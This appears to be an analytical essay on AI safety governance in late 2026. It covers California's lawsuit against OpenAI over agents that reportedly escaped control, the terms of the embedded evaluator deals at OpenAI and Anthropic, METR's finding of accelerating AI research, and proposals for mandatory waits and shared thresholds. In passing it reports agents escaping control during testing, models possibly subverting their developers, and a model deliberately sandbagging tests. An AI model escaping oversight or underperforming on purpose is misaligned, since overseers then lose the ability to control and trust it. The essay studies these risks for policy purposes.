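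If the law had existed in 2023, the original pledge would have been hard to challenge, because a prosecutor would have had to show that OpenAI didn't mean it at the time. Jason Kwon's letter of July 2024 would have been easier to challenge, because he told senators that OpenAI was continuing to uphold the commitment, a claim about present conduct that allocation records could contradict. Even then, the schedule was vague enough that OpenAI might have been able to argue that most of the compute was not yet due.

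California is already testing a similar argument under older law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident on November 16, 2026, claiming that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, after assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. Logs and staff messages could be evidence of whether that assurance was true.

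Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and also claimed public nuisance. He wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation proven at trial, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 violations, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

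An injunction could matter more than the money because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported them.

Legal risk of this kind gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will prefer "we aim to" to "we will" and will want to remove any numerical target the company might miss. Companies already show signs of this caution. OpenAI keeps a separate governance document for Californian and European law. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic described its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic gave other reasons for its changes, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law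 caused them.

Fewer promises might be an improvement if people could rely on them. Superalignment's researchers would probably have been better off with a guaranteed 3% than a disputed 20%. SB 53 also stops companies from dropping whole subjects from their frameworks, and it requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. But companies can still lower their standards openly unless legislators write minimum standards into the law.

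### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
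|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | May need OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees tell it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
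| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |

Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that it would show in their reasoning. Apollo is looking for evidence against claims that OpenAI needs to be true, as a good reviewer of a safety case would.

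OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Conversations are subject to a stricter rule, under which Apollo can publish something important an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, but readers would then learn only that information is missing, not whether it was serious.

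Critics say the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

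Staff may also hesitate to speak freely. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point about access.

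As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the biggest omission for anyone asking whether findings lead to action. A planned second assessment by Transluce comes closest to such a check. It would last about eight weeks in early 2027 and include information on how test results inform release decisions, which Transluce could use to examine a decision like the one to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

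### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic gives METR much broader access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

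Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what they cover. The terms followed difficult negotiations, and days earlier Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the dispute.

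Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and the biosecurity group SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic can therefore block publication of this review, though it has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

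Neither company has described a neutral person or body to settle disputes over redactions. The assessor can complain publicly, but this harms the company only if people pay attention. None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run, internal use or a release.

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but not similar authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. METR has some financial independence because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. It does accept free use of AI models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

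### What outside reviews have achieved so far

As of December 2026, the new embedded programmes don't seem to have published any results. If the work began when OpenAI announced it, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March.

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research ran for three weeks in July and August, with one researcher from each group. OpenAI received a 61-page report on weaknesses in its monitoring, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose which parts it had removed, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Because the pilot gave engineers specific faults to fix, it probably did more for OpenAI's security than for public accountability.

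Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports have been more open but slow. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report, according to the dates in METR's list of publications. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested that model before release, but a careful review of a company's argument can easily appear after the company has acted on it.

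In a report published on November 5, the assessor METR made a serious finding about the speed of Anthropic's research. Drawing on internal data and staff interviews from August 12 to October 29, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

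This is very close to a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons likely related to automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but described this as her own reading. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on how one reads the rule. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. That falls short if AI must account for the whole doubling, but meets the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause.

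This much uncertainty would have triggered the stronger protections under the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require a delay, because the requirement to delay also depends on evidence about competitors.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy. He also defended Anthropic's heavy redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it. Outsiders can't tell whether the study influenced the training delay that Amodei announced 25 days later.

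### Proposals for binding gates

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI development to slow down, although he had seen little sense in this in 2023. He explained that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but current ones are capable enough to study. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment.

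His November essay outlines legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and slow the advance of the strongest models more generally. It would include a power to block training and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successors, compared with 14 days for Anthropic's own experimental wait.

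The longer wait would limit how often AI could improve itself. If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds a year in which one model helps build the next, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, a 90-day wait would often leave its researchers working with a model two or three generations old.

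Calendar rules are easy to check because nobody has to agree on how dangerous a model is, but they delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Officials with the power to block training could respond to particular dangers, but that power would be weak if they had to prove that a planned run was unsafe, as engineers had to before the Challenger launch.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capability thresholds that developers would share. At present, each company sets the thresholds in its own framework and can revise them, as Anthropic did in May with its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A shared threshold would be harder to change without others noticing, and a careful company that stopped at it would fall less far behind if its competitors had to stop there too. But the companies would also need to share tests. Otherwise, each could choose tests that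 put its model just below the threshold. A model that recognised a test might also deliberately do badly on it.

A fixed wait and a shared threshold would work well together, because the wait would give evaluators time to test each new model and the threshold would determine what happened if they found a problem. Neither was law by December 2026.

Amodei also believes that voluntary steps can spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. Embedded evaluators are a good test of this theory. OpenAI quickly copied the promise, then adopted a much weaker version. Competition can evidently get another company to start a practice, but a law may be needed to make the versions equivalent.

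### Entrenchment, slow regulators and foreign competitors

Large companies can afford auditors, lawyers and secure offices for evaluators more easily than newcomers can. A law based on Anthropic's proposals might therefore protect Anthropic from competition, and critics have accused the company of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers, as California does with its revenue test. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would help companies that are behind. The difficult case is a new company about to overtake the leaders, because it would face the full cost of the rules before it had the leaders' income.

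Regulators may also be too slow. If an agency took six months to approve a training run, the wait would amount to an unplanned pause. Officials might also forbid useful work because they would get the blame for an accident but not for a delay. A deadline would help, but an agency without enough experts might then approve everything when time ran out. Embedded evaluators could shorten reviews because they would already know the systems, but there are few of them. METR is the only organisation with Anthropic's highest level of access, and it has also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run.

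Foreign competition is the hardest of these problems. If American developers wait while Chinese ones continue, the United States could lose its lead without making the most advanced models much safer. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants to keep restrictions on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China.

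A modest wait sets research back by less than its full length. If a new model would double researchers' speed, a 90-day wait would set them back 45 days, only slightly more than Anthropic's six-week training delay. Repeated waits could still use up the American lead over Chinese models, unless Chinese developers also slowed down or had trouble getting chips. Better security would help protect the lead, since a competitor that steals a model's weights doesn't have to train the model.
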